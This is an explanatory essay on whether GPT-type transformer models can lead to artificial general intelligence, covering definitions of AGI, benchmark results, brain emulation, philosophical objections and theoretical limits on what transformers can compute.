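# Whether GPT-type models can lead to artificial general intelligence, and how to tell their present limits from limits of the architecture

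## What is a GPT-type architecture, and what would it mean for it to reach general intelligence?

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the name OpenAI gave to a series of language models it began releasing in 2018. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use the same general design. Such a model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software picks one piece, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces everything the model writes, including essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs.

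Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether GPT-type models can become one. Some expect larger models of the same kind to get there, others expect the model to become one part of a larger system, and others think general intelligence needs a different design. Much of the disagreement comes from the terms, because "GPT" is used for half a dozen separate things and "AGI" has several definitions, so the same machine can qualify under one and not another.

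### From text to the next token

A transformer, the kind of neural network inside a GPT, works on numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers first. A separate program splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A table matches each token to a long list of numbers learned during training (12,288 numbers in GPT-3). The model combines this list with information about the token's position in the text, and all later steps are arithmetic on the resulting lists.

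The lists pass upward through a fixed stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between positions. Take the words "The vase fell off the shelf, and it". At the position of "it" the starting list identifies a pronoun and nothing more. For every position the layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "it" with the key at each earlier position, which gives each of those positions a score, and it turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the list at "it". If "vase" scores 2, "shelf" scores 0 and the rest are negligible, the weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12, and the list at "it" now mostly carries information about the vase. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey of transformers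 and their rivals, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d_k is the length of each key. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A GPT-type model also restricts each position to drawing on itself and earlier positions. After attention, a second small network in the same layer processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the updated lists.

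After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Software draws a token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the model runs again on the longer text. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model uses as many layers to produce a token that completes a cliché as one that completes a hard sum. It has to generate more tokens to do more steps of computation, which is why writing out intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before the answer helps.

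Training sets the numbers, or weights, that govern all these computations. The basic objective is to make the token that really came next as probable as possible:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x_t for the token at position t of a real text, and p for the probability the model assigned to that token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, that position adds 0.22 to the loss L; at a probability of 0.01 it would add 4.6. The training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the total, over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and whatever a user tells the model affects it only through the text in its context window, which is the tokens it can take into account at once.

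### What changed between GPT-3 and the agents of 2026

When someone says that "GPTs can't do this", the word may refer to any row of the following table.

| Ingredient | GPT-3 (2020) | Reasoning agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 96 transformer layers | Still mostly transformers; some models mix in cheaper kinds of layer |
| First training objective | Predict the next token | The same |
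| Data | About 300 billion tokens of text | Far more text, plus images, sound and problems with checkable answers |
| Scale | 175 billion weights, a window of 2,048 tokens | Much more computation, windows of up to millions of tokens |
| Later reinforcement learning | None | Extensive: training rewards outputs that pass a check |
| Harness (the software around the model) | A text box | Memory, tools, code execution, long working sessions |

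The top two rows have changed least. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and developers have looked for ways to reduce it. Fichtl and colleagues describe hybrid models that use full attention in only some layers, one in four in Kimi Linear and one in eight in MiniMax-01. The other layers need less computation because they compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. These hybrids still produce one token at a time from what came before, so they are borderline GPT-type models, and a theorem about pure transformers need not hold for them. The leading companies publish much less about their designs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how it works. We can reasonably infer from OpenAI's earlier models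 that Astra is a GPT-type model, but we don't know for certain.

The larger changes are further down the table. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its latest benchmark. Until about 2024, progress came mainly from applying more data and computation to next-token prediction. That did little to raise scores on the foundation's first test, a set of small coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. In March 2026, models with no further reasoning step still did poorly on it. Scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers had found in 2022 that prompting a language model to write out its steps could improve its answers, and OpenAI later trained its models to do this. A technique that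 is part of the harness one year can be part of the model a few years later, so a claim such as "the model can't do it without scaffolding" soon goes out of date.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

The most familiar definition of AGI is a system that performs most cognitive tasks as well as people do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies both. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and its tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper scores ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity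 to take in new information and keep it. The equal weights are debatable, since nothing in the theory makes reaction speed and the like worth as much as reasoning, but changing them would not affect the zero.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquires its skills, so a company could in principle meet the test by training for one occupation after another at enormous expense. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set aside the economic question, and their score measures cognitive abilities but doesn't directly predict automation.

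Chollet defines AGI by its ability to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. To score each level, the benchmark divides the human's action count by the machine's and squares the result, with a cap for machines that use fewer actions than the human. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%.

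A person or machine can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. A bright ten-year-old picks up unfamiliar games quickly but does almost no economically valuable work. A machine trained at length for every existing job could be very productive yet unable to handle a new kind of task.

Different definitions of AGI also give different results for actual systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used the main families of definition to test the claim that current models are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed the loose performance test but failed the psychometric test of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's test of learning. The economic test was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about labour. The grouping of definitions and the scoring are one author's judgement,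 and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

One of those verdicts now needs revisiting. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, and in the more favourable setup it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is better than human efficiency by the benchmark's own measure. The foundation still declined to call Astra an AGI, and was right to, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the definition covers any skill a human can acquire. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models and a co-author of the psychometric definition, also called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. The economic question stayed open too. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* that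 OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still closed the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) quotes in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. That isn't the test in the Charter. A forecast that "GPTs will reach AGI by 2030" could come true under Brockman's usage but not under Chollet's.

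### The ladder of claims

Even with the definition settled, "GPTs can lead to AGI" may mean several things. From the boldest claim about GPTs to the outright denial, they run roughly as follows:

1. The present recipe, made larger, is enough.
2. A transformer trained only to predict text is enough.
3. A transformer is enough, given the right training of whatever kind: text, video, robot actions, reinforcement learning.
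4. A transformer is enough as part of a larger system, whose other parts supply what it lacks.
5. General intelligence needs a different architecture, and a transformer need not be in it at all.

The claim about the present recipe changes meaning as the recipe changes. In the 2020 debate over GPT-3, "the present recipe" meant text prediction. By 2026 it includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, so someone who says today that scaling will suffice is not necessarily claiming that text prediction alone will. Evidence against one claim also does not always count against another. The poor scores of purely predictive models on grid puzzles are evidence against text prediction alone, but not against the claim that some other training would suffice, because further training raised the scores.

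A GPT-type model is a *route* to AGI if one of the first three claims is true, meaning that a suitably trained transformer is itself the general intelligence. It is only a *component* if those three are false and the fourth is true, meaning that the finished system contains a transformer but gets some ability essential to its generality from elsewhere.

A harness makes this line harder to draw, because every useful model has one. A person using a notebook and a calculator is still doing the thinking, and it seems fair to treat a model the same way. Astra scored 62.7% in a setup that carried forward only the notes it had selected. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. Both setups provide general-purpose storage and no advice about the games, so both results are evidence about whether the model is a route to general intelligence.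 In a further experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. These tools were also the model's own work, but the human players had no such help, so the comparison with them no longer holds.

It is different when the harness contains the skill. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% inside a harness built by outside researchers. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation attributed the success to a handcrafted strategy, so part of the intelligence on display belonged to the engineers. If a second learned system had supplied the strategy, the transformer would have been a component in the full sense. Some cases fall in between, such as a system with a separate memory that itself learns over time. For these, it is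 useful to ask which part would have to be replaced before the system could handle something new.

People who think general intelligence needs a different architecture don't have to predict that progress in language models will stop. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) regretting the word "plateau" in the title. Byrnes compares language models to chess engines, which get stronger every year but will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and remain bad at others that matter more. The comparison clarifies the position but doesn't support it, and Byrnes withholds the supporting reasons out of concern that publishing them could speed up dangerous AI. Byrnes also allows for a weaker version, in which progress in language models slows so much that another approach reaches general intelligence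 first. This version is a forecast about what will happen first, so it is consistent with believing that transformers are capable of general intelligence.

### Current limits and architectural limits

Arguments about any rung usually start from something that models get wrong. A *current limit* is a failure of today's models that better testing, training, scale or tools could remove without a change of architecture. An *architectural limit* is something that no model with that architecture can do, regardless of its training, scale or testing.

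A failure alone rarely shows whether it comes from a model's present limits or from its architecture. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had low scores on ARC-AGI-3, and no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled, and that it solved all six levels of that game, when the company switched on one setting that retained the model's earlier reasoning and another that condensed long histories. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such a finding, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed a large gain from the same kind of change. Much of what could have looked like an inability to explore an unfamiliar world was forgetting caused by the test setup.

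The context window is a simple example of an architectural limit. GPT-3 could not use a token 3,000 places back unless something within its 2,048-token window still carried the information. Training cannot change this, and a wider window only moves the boundary. But software that saves notes and pastes them back into the window gets around the limit easily. A system that includes such software may not have the limit even though the model does, so anyone who claims that the architecture cannot do something has to specify what counts as part of the architecture.

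The two kinds of limit also require different proof. One success is enough to show that a task is within the architecture's capacity, provided that the model did the work and not the harness. Proving that a task is beyond the architecture takes a mathematical argument covering every possible setting of the weights, because however many attempts have failed, the next training run might succeed. There are also cases where suitable weights exist but no practical amount of data or computing would find them. This is not strictly a limit of the architecture, but its practical effect is nearly the same.

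## If the brain is purely physical, must some architecture achieve general intelligence?

Some doubts about GPT-type models are really doubts about machines of any kind, so it helps to ask first whether any architecture could be generally intelligent. The usual argument that one could starts from the human brain:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. It works by physical processes alone.
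3. A machine can reproduce those processes, or simulate them closely enough to behave the same way.
4. So some architecture that people could build is generally intelligent.

Premise 1 is safe, because the usual definitions of AGI use human intelligence as the standard. Premise 2 is physicalism about the brain, the view that its abilities depend on nothing non-physical. Together they establish only that one kind of physical object, the brain, is generally intelligent, which falls well short of the conclusion. Something can be purely physical without anyone being able to build it, as the Sun is. It is also conceivable that the brain obeys physical laws that no computer program can reproduce.

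The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which combines two claims. The first is that people could make something artificial, from whatever material, that does what a brain does. The second is that an ordinary digital computer could do this by running a program. GPT-type models run on digital computers, so only the second claim could support the view that they can achieve general intelligence.

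### From brains to machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average person. He uses "machine" to mean a set of parts that interact according to laws, like any other organ, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead, stop people from using that capacity.

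Chalmers defends the claim about emulation by saying that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and that this is enough to emulate any machine. The argument holds only in principle, since a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, more than any foreseeable computer could track.

A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch holds that such a computer can also reproduce, in as much detail as we like, anything that the laws of physics require an object to do. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he concluded that AGI must be possible because the brain is a physical object. A reviewer in *Why no AGI?* (2015) found the appeal to universality unnecessary, since if a brain can be generally intelligent, a machine presumably can be too. But this simpler argument works only if "machine" covers devices of every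 kind, including artificial brains grown in a dish. Showing that a computer program could be generally intelligent still requires something like universality.

Deutsch's result assumes quantum physics as we know it, and its universal machine is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can solve any problem a quantum computer can, but for some problems the known methods take exponentially longer. If the brain relied on large-scale quantum computing, a program to simulate it on an ordinary computer would still exist, but it might be too slow to be useful. Most physicists doubt that the brain works this way, because warm, wet tissue destroys delicate quantum states very quickly.

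*Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes a practical route. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that simulating some intermediate level, perhaps neurons and their connections, would reproduce all the higher-level behaviour, which would make the task far smaller than simulating atoms. The parts at that level would also have to be simple enough to model, and some computer would have to be big enough to run them all. They thought emulation, unlike artificial intelligence, looked achievable by extending existing technology. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, though this doesn't show that they were wrong about what emulation requires.

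Chalmers also has an argument that doesn't involve copying the brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument is closer to how developers make GPT-type models, since training is also a blind process of small improvements. But Chalmers concedes that evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat, and we couldn't easily tell if it had. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had produced it. Evolution's success therefore proves that intelligence can arise by natural means, but it is weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

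### How far emulation has come

The most direct way to confirm premise 3 would be to emulate a brain and see whether the result behaves like a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts and distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Building an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both.

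The mapping has gone well. Researchers slice a preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. The first complete map, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish has cut this to about $100, and several complete maps of the adult fruit fly brain now exist.

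Recording neural activity is much further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet captured the individual electrical pulses of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how each one responds to its inputs. Researchers have to estimate those properties from recordings, and many different model settings can fit the same recordings. They rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal, and most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Even models of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons and a wiring map dating from the 1980s, reproduce only specific behaviours.

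In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software model of 139,255 fruit fly neurons and about fifty million connections driving a simulated fly body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that each neuron in the model just adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The recognisable behaviour of such a simple model is some evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's intermediate level. But the model's connections don't change with experience, so the fly cannot form a memory. That is a large omission for general intelligence, because an emulated person who couldn't learn would fail Chollet's definition of AGI. A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September. It gives modellers more wiring to work with, but not the rules by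 which connections change during learning.

Larger brains are also harder to emulate. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that brains with under a million neurons might be faithfully emulated within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Compared with a fruit fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human about a million times as many. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At the lower rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Better software could cut this dramatically, because most of the cost is human proofreading.

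Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Research teams have already used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain, though with simplified neurons. The hardware can therefore handle networks of that size, but modellers have no map of a human brain showing how the neurons connect. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists regard human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. The institute may be optimistic because its own scientists work on the problem.

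Some projects that sound like brain emulation have a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learned to predict brain activity could be valuable to medicine without going through the same internal steps as a brain, and its success would then provide little evidence about emulation.

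None of this confirms premise 3 for a human brain. The failures are only weak evidence against it, because the modellers know their data has large gaps. Failure would be stronger evidence if researchers had complete wiring and activity data for a worm, included its chemistry, and still could not reproduce its behaviour.

### Could thought be beyond computation?

Some critics think that no amount of data would help, because human thought does things no program can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, for any set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic. If the rules are consistent, G is true but the rules cannot prove it. A computer that proves theorems follows some such set of rules. Lucas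 and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the computer's G is true, and so can do something the computer can't. The same reasoning applies to any other computer, so they conclude that no computer can match a human mathematician.

The weak step is "can see that G is true". G is true only if the rules are consistent, so the mathematician has to know that they are. This may be easy for a short textbook system, but a program that captured a mathematician's whole way of reasoning would be immensely long, and nobody could tell just by looking that it contained no contradiction. It might well contain one, since mathematicians make mistakes. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the rules are consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that too.

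Chalmers's reply grants more to critics such as Penrose, who accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits the same processes. Such a device would be an artificial general intelligence, though not a digital computer. So if Penrose is right, AGI may be possible but out of reach for GPT-type models and anything else that runs on ordinary chips. There is little evidence for his theory, which requires both physics beyond present quantum mechanics and neurons that make use of it.

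Hubert Dreyfus, another early critic of AI, objected that people don't think by following explicit rules. This was a serious problem for the AI programs of the 1970s, which researchers wrote as lists of rules. The objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because training them doesn't produce a list of rules.

That leaves outright dualism, the view that something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes behaviour in a way a machine couldn't copy. He doesn't treat the matter as closed, though, and while it remains open the argument isn't a proof. If premise 2 is only very probable, the conclusion is at best very probable too.

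### Is the brain too complex to model?

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Landgrebe and Smith, accepts that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics but denies that computers can achieve general intelligence. It argues that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. It claims that no such model can exist for a complex system like the brain. The book concludes that AGI and a machine with the general abilities of a crow are both as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

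They define a complex system as, among other things, one whose behaviour depends on its long history, not just its last step or two, and can't be captured by averages over time. Turbulent flow is one of their simpler examples. A model of such a system may start out accurate, but its errors grow exponentially, so it soon diverges from the real system.

William Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown impossibility in the sense they intend. Their own example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They survey the mathematical methods we have, find them inadequate, and cite the opinion of physicists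 such as Feynman and Heisenberg that no better ones will turn up. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith even rely on a complex systems textbook that describes such systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport's other reply, that AGI doesn't need a perfect model, is more important. A weather program cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, because small errors grow just as Landgrebe and Smith describe, but it can still simulate a year of realistic weather. Likewise, an emulation of a particular woman would soon behave differently from her. But a bad night's sleep would also soon make her behave differently from how she otherwise would have, and she would be no less intelligent. Human-level intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

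This reply seems to refute the demand for exact prediction. A more modest worry remains, which is that the errors might add up to behaviour no functioning person would show, just as a poor weather program can drift into a climate that could not exist. Whether that happens depends on the model and on which details of the brain matter, so only experiments can settle it.

For GPT-type models, the most important premise is that emulation is the *only* way to achieve general intelligence. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, even though rockets exist. Landgrebe and Smith did consider other routes, including training a neural network on conversations, but held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data for a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Their book appeared in the same week as ChatGPT. By July 2023,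 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did what they had ruled out, though he denied that it understood what it wrote. Their 2025 second edition keeps the core argument unchanged. Their claim about conversation was a concrete prediction from the theory, and it failed by any ordinary standard, which is a reason to trust the theory less on other questions.

### Simulation and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person can answer written questions in Chinese well enough to satisfy a native speaker, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. On his view, a simulation of a brain needn't understand anything, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

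Searle accepted that the brain is a physical machine. His objection also doesn't undermine the argument about performance, because he assumes that the room gives good answers. The psychometric, economic and learning-based definitions of AGI all concern what a system can do, so a machine could satisfy them all without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Chalmers deals with the objection by stipulating that intelligence consists of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A system with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

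Searle's argument can also be answered on its own terms. Rapaport argues that an emulation can be the real thing when what it copies is itself information processing. A program that simulates addition really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. Chalmers argues elsewhere in the same paper that a copy of the brain's internal organisation would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. These replies matter a great deal for whether a machine could be conscious or have interests of its own, but we can leave them open when asking about AGI. If some ability required real understanding, a machine without it would perform badly, and tests could reveal this.

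### Is learning human-like cognition intractable?

The objections so far concern whether a suitable program exists. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem. It treats cognition as usefully thought of as computation and has no objection in principle to the existence of such a program, but it claims to prove that nobody could feasibly obtain one by learning from human data. It concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". If this is right, it counts against GPT-type models more than any other approach, since they learn mostly from what people have written.

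The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance. In the formal statement that Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, reproduces, the program must satisfy

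$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution the examples come from, n measures the size of the situations, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that are appropriate in situation s. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are appropriate, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The engineer's search also needs only a small chance of finding such a program. The claimed result is so strong because these requirements are very weak.

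The proof shows that a method for meeting this standard would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, we receive examples that each pair a string of bits with a single answer bit. We are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the answer bit every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and we have to say which. If Dr Ingenia's learning method, given these examples, returns a program that beats chance, the answer is "perfect". If it repeatedly fails, the answer is "chance". A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is almost certainly impossible, such a method almost certainly doesn't exist.

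Guerzhoy found that the flaw is an inconsistent definition of 𝒟. In the informal discussion, 𝒟 is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because the distributions that make that problem hard are artificial ones. The proof therefore shows that no method learns efficiently from *every* distribution, which computer scientists have known in essence since the 1980s. Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases remains open.

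Guerzhoy substitutes other tasks for human cognition. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would rule out a machine learning to recognise objects in photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Similarly, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy when every clause has just two terms.

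Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by pointing to parts of human behaviour that really are unlearnable, such as the output of a person who works through a cryptographic scrambling procedure by hand. Guerzhoy replies that people do such things with pen and paper, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Any repair would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like cognition is learnable.

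The low bar also counts against the original claim, because today's language models respond appropriately far more often than chance across an enormous range of situations. That would be surprising if the theorem applied to human behaviour. These successes don't strictly refute the claim, since the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations get larger, which no finite list of successes can settle. But anyone who thinks human behaviour is among the hard cases now has to show that it is. Even a repaired proof wouldn't defeat the argument from the brain, because someone emulating a brain would copy its wiring and measure its neurons, and wouldn't have to infer a mind from its behaviour.

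### What the conclusion leaves open

If the premises hold, some buildable architecture is generally intelligent. The premises don't identify that architecture, and proving that something exists can be much easier than finding it. A computer can show within seconds that a 600-digit number is not prime, and so has smaller factors, but finding those factors might take longer than the age of the universe. Something similar may be true of minds. *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes a proof by Rich, de Haan and colleagues that working out the mental process behind observed behaviour is intractable in general, even with complete and error-free data. Like the theorem about learning, this general result doesn't establish whether the human case is hard, but it is a reason not to assume that what exists must be easy to find.

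Chalmers named four possible routes to human-level AI, which were emulating the brain, evolving a population of programs, writing an AI directly, and machine learning, and thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and would have been surprised to see it before 2040. Chalmers based those estimates on a judgement about the history of AI research, since the argument itself allows centuries and makes an exception for disasters and deliberate restraint.

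The argument also doesn't establish how much energy or data an artificial system would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less data than a language model, but the conclusion would still be true if an artificial system needed a power station to think as well as one person. That system would be a general intelligence by the psychometric definition but would have almost no economic importance.

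People who accept the argument can therefore disagree about whether GPT-type models will lead to AGI. Deutsch was certain that AGI is possible and that existing programming techniques wouldn't produce it. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thought it would take a major breakthrough in understanding how cognition works. Rapaport defends the possibility of AGI against Landgrebe and Smith, but in 2023 he expected it to come from combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods. People who think larger transformers will be enough accept the same premises.

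The differences between GPTs and brains don't settle whether GPTs can lead to AGI either. Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary as their example of a simulation that is not an emulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. So GPT-type models are not early brain emulations, and progress in emulating fruit fly brains is not evidence that GPTs can reach general intelligence. But an AGI doesn't need to reproduce a particular person's memories. The brain is only one example of a design that works, which doesn't rule out others that work quite differently, just as aircraft fly without feathers.

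The argument removes the objection that no machine could ever be generally intelligent, for GPT-type models and every other architecture alike. To show that GPT-type models in particular could be generally intelligent, we need a premise about transformers themselves. One candidate is that a transformer with enough room to write intermediate steps can run any program, and so could run one that simulates a brain. Even then, training would have to find the right weights.

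## What can a GPT-type architecture compute in principle?

The idea that a transformer could run any program, including one that simulates a brain, concerns expressive power, which is the set of computations an architecture can carry out with some setting of its weights. How much a transformer can compute depends mostly on how much it may write before it answers. A transformer that has to answer immediately can compute surprisingly little, while one with unlimited room for intermediate steps can compute anything a computer can.

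### A single pass through the layers

Theorists usually study a single pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits suit transformers because both do most of their work in parallel and very little in sequence.

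TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Majority gates make these circuits good at counting. The circuits can also add or multiply together a long list of whole numbers without extra depth.

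Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can't solve anything outside TC0. Most of the computation in a layer happens separately at each position and involves only short numbers, so a shallow circuit can reproduce it. Attention averages over every position in the text, but majority gates can compute that average at a fixed depth too. Each layer therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, so the depth of the whole circuit grows with the number of layers but not with the length of the text.

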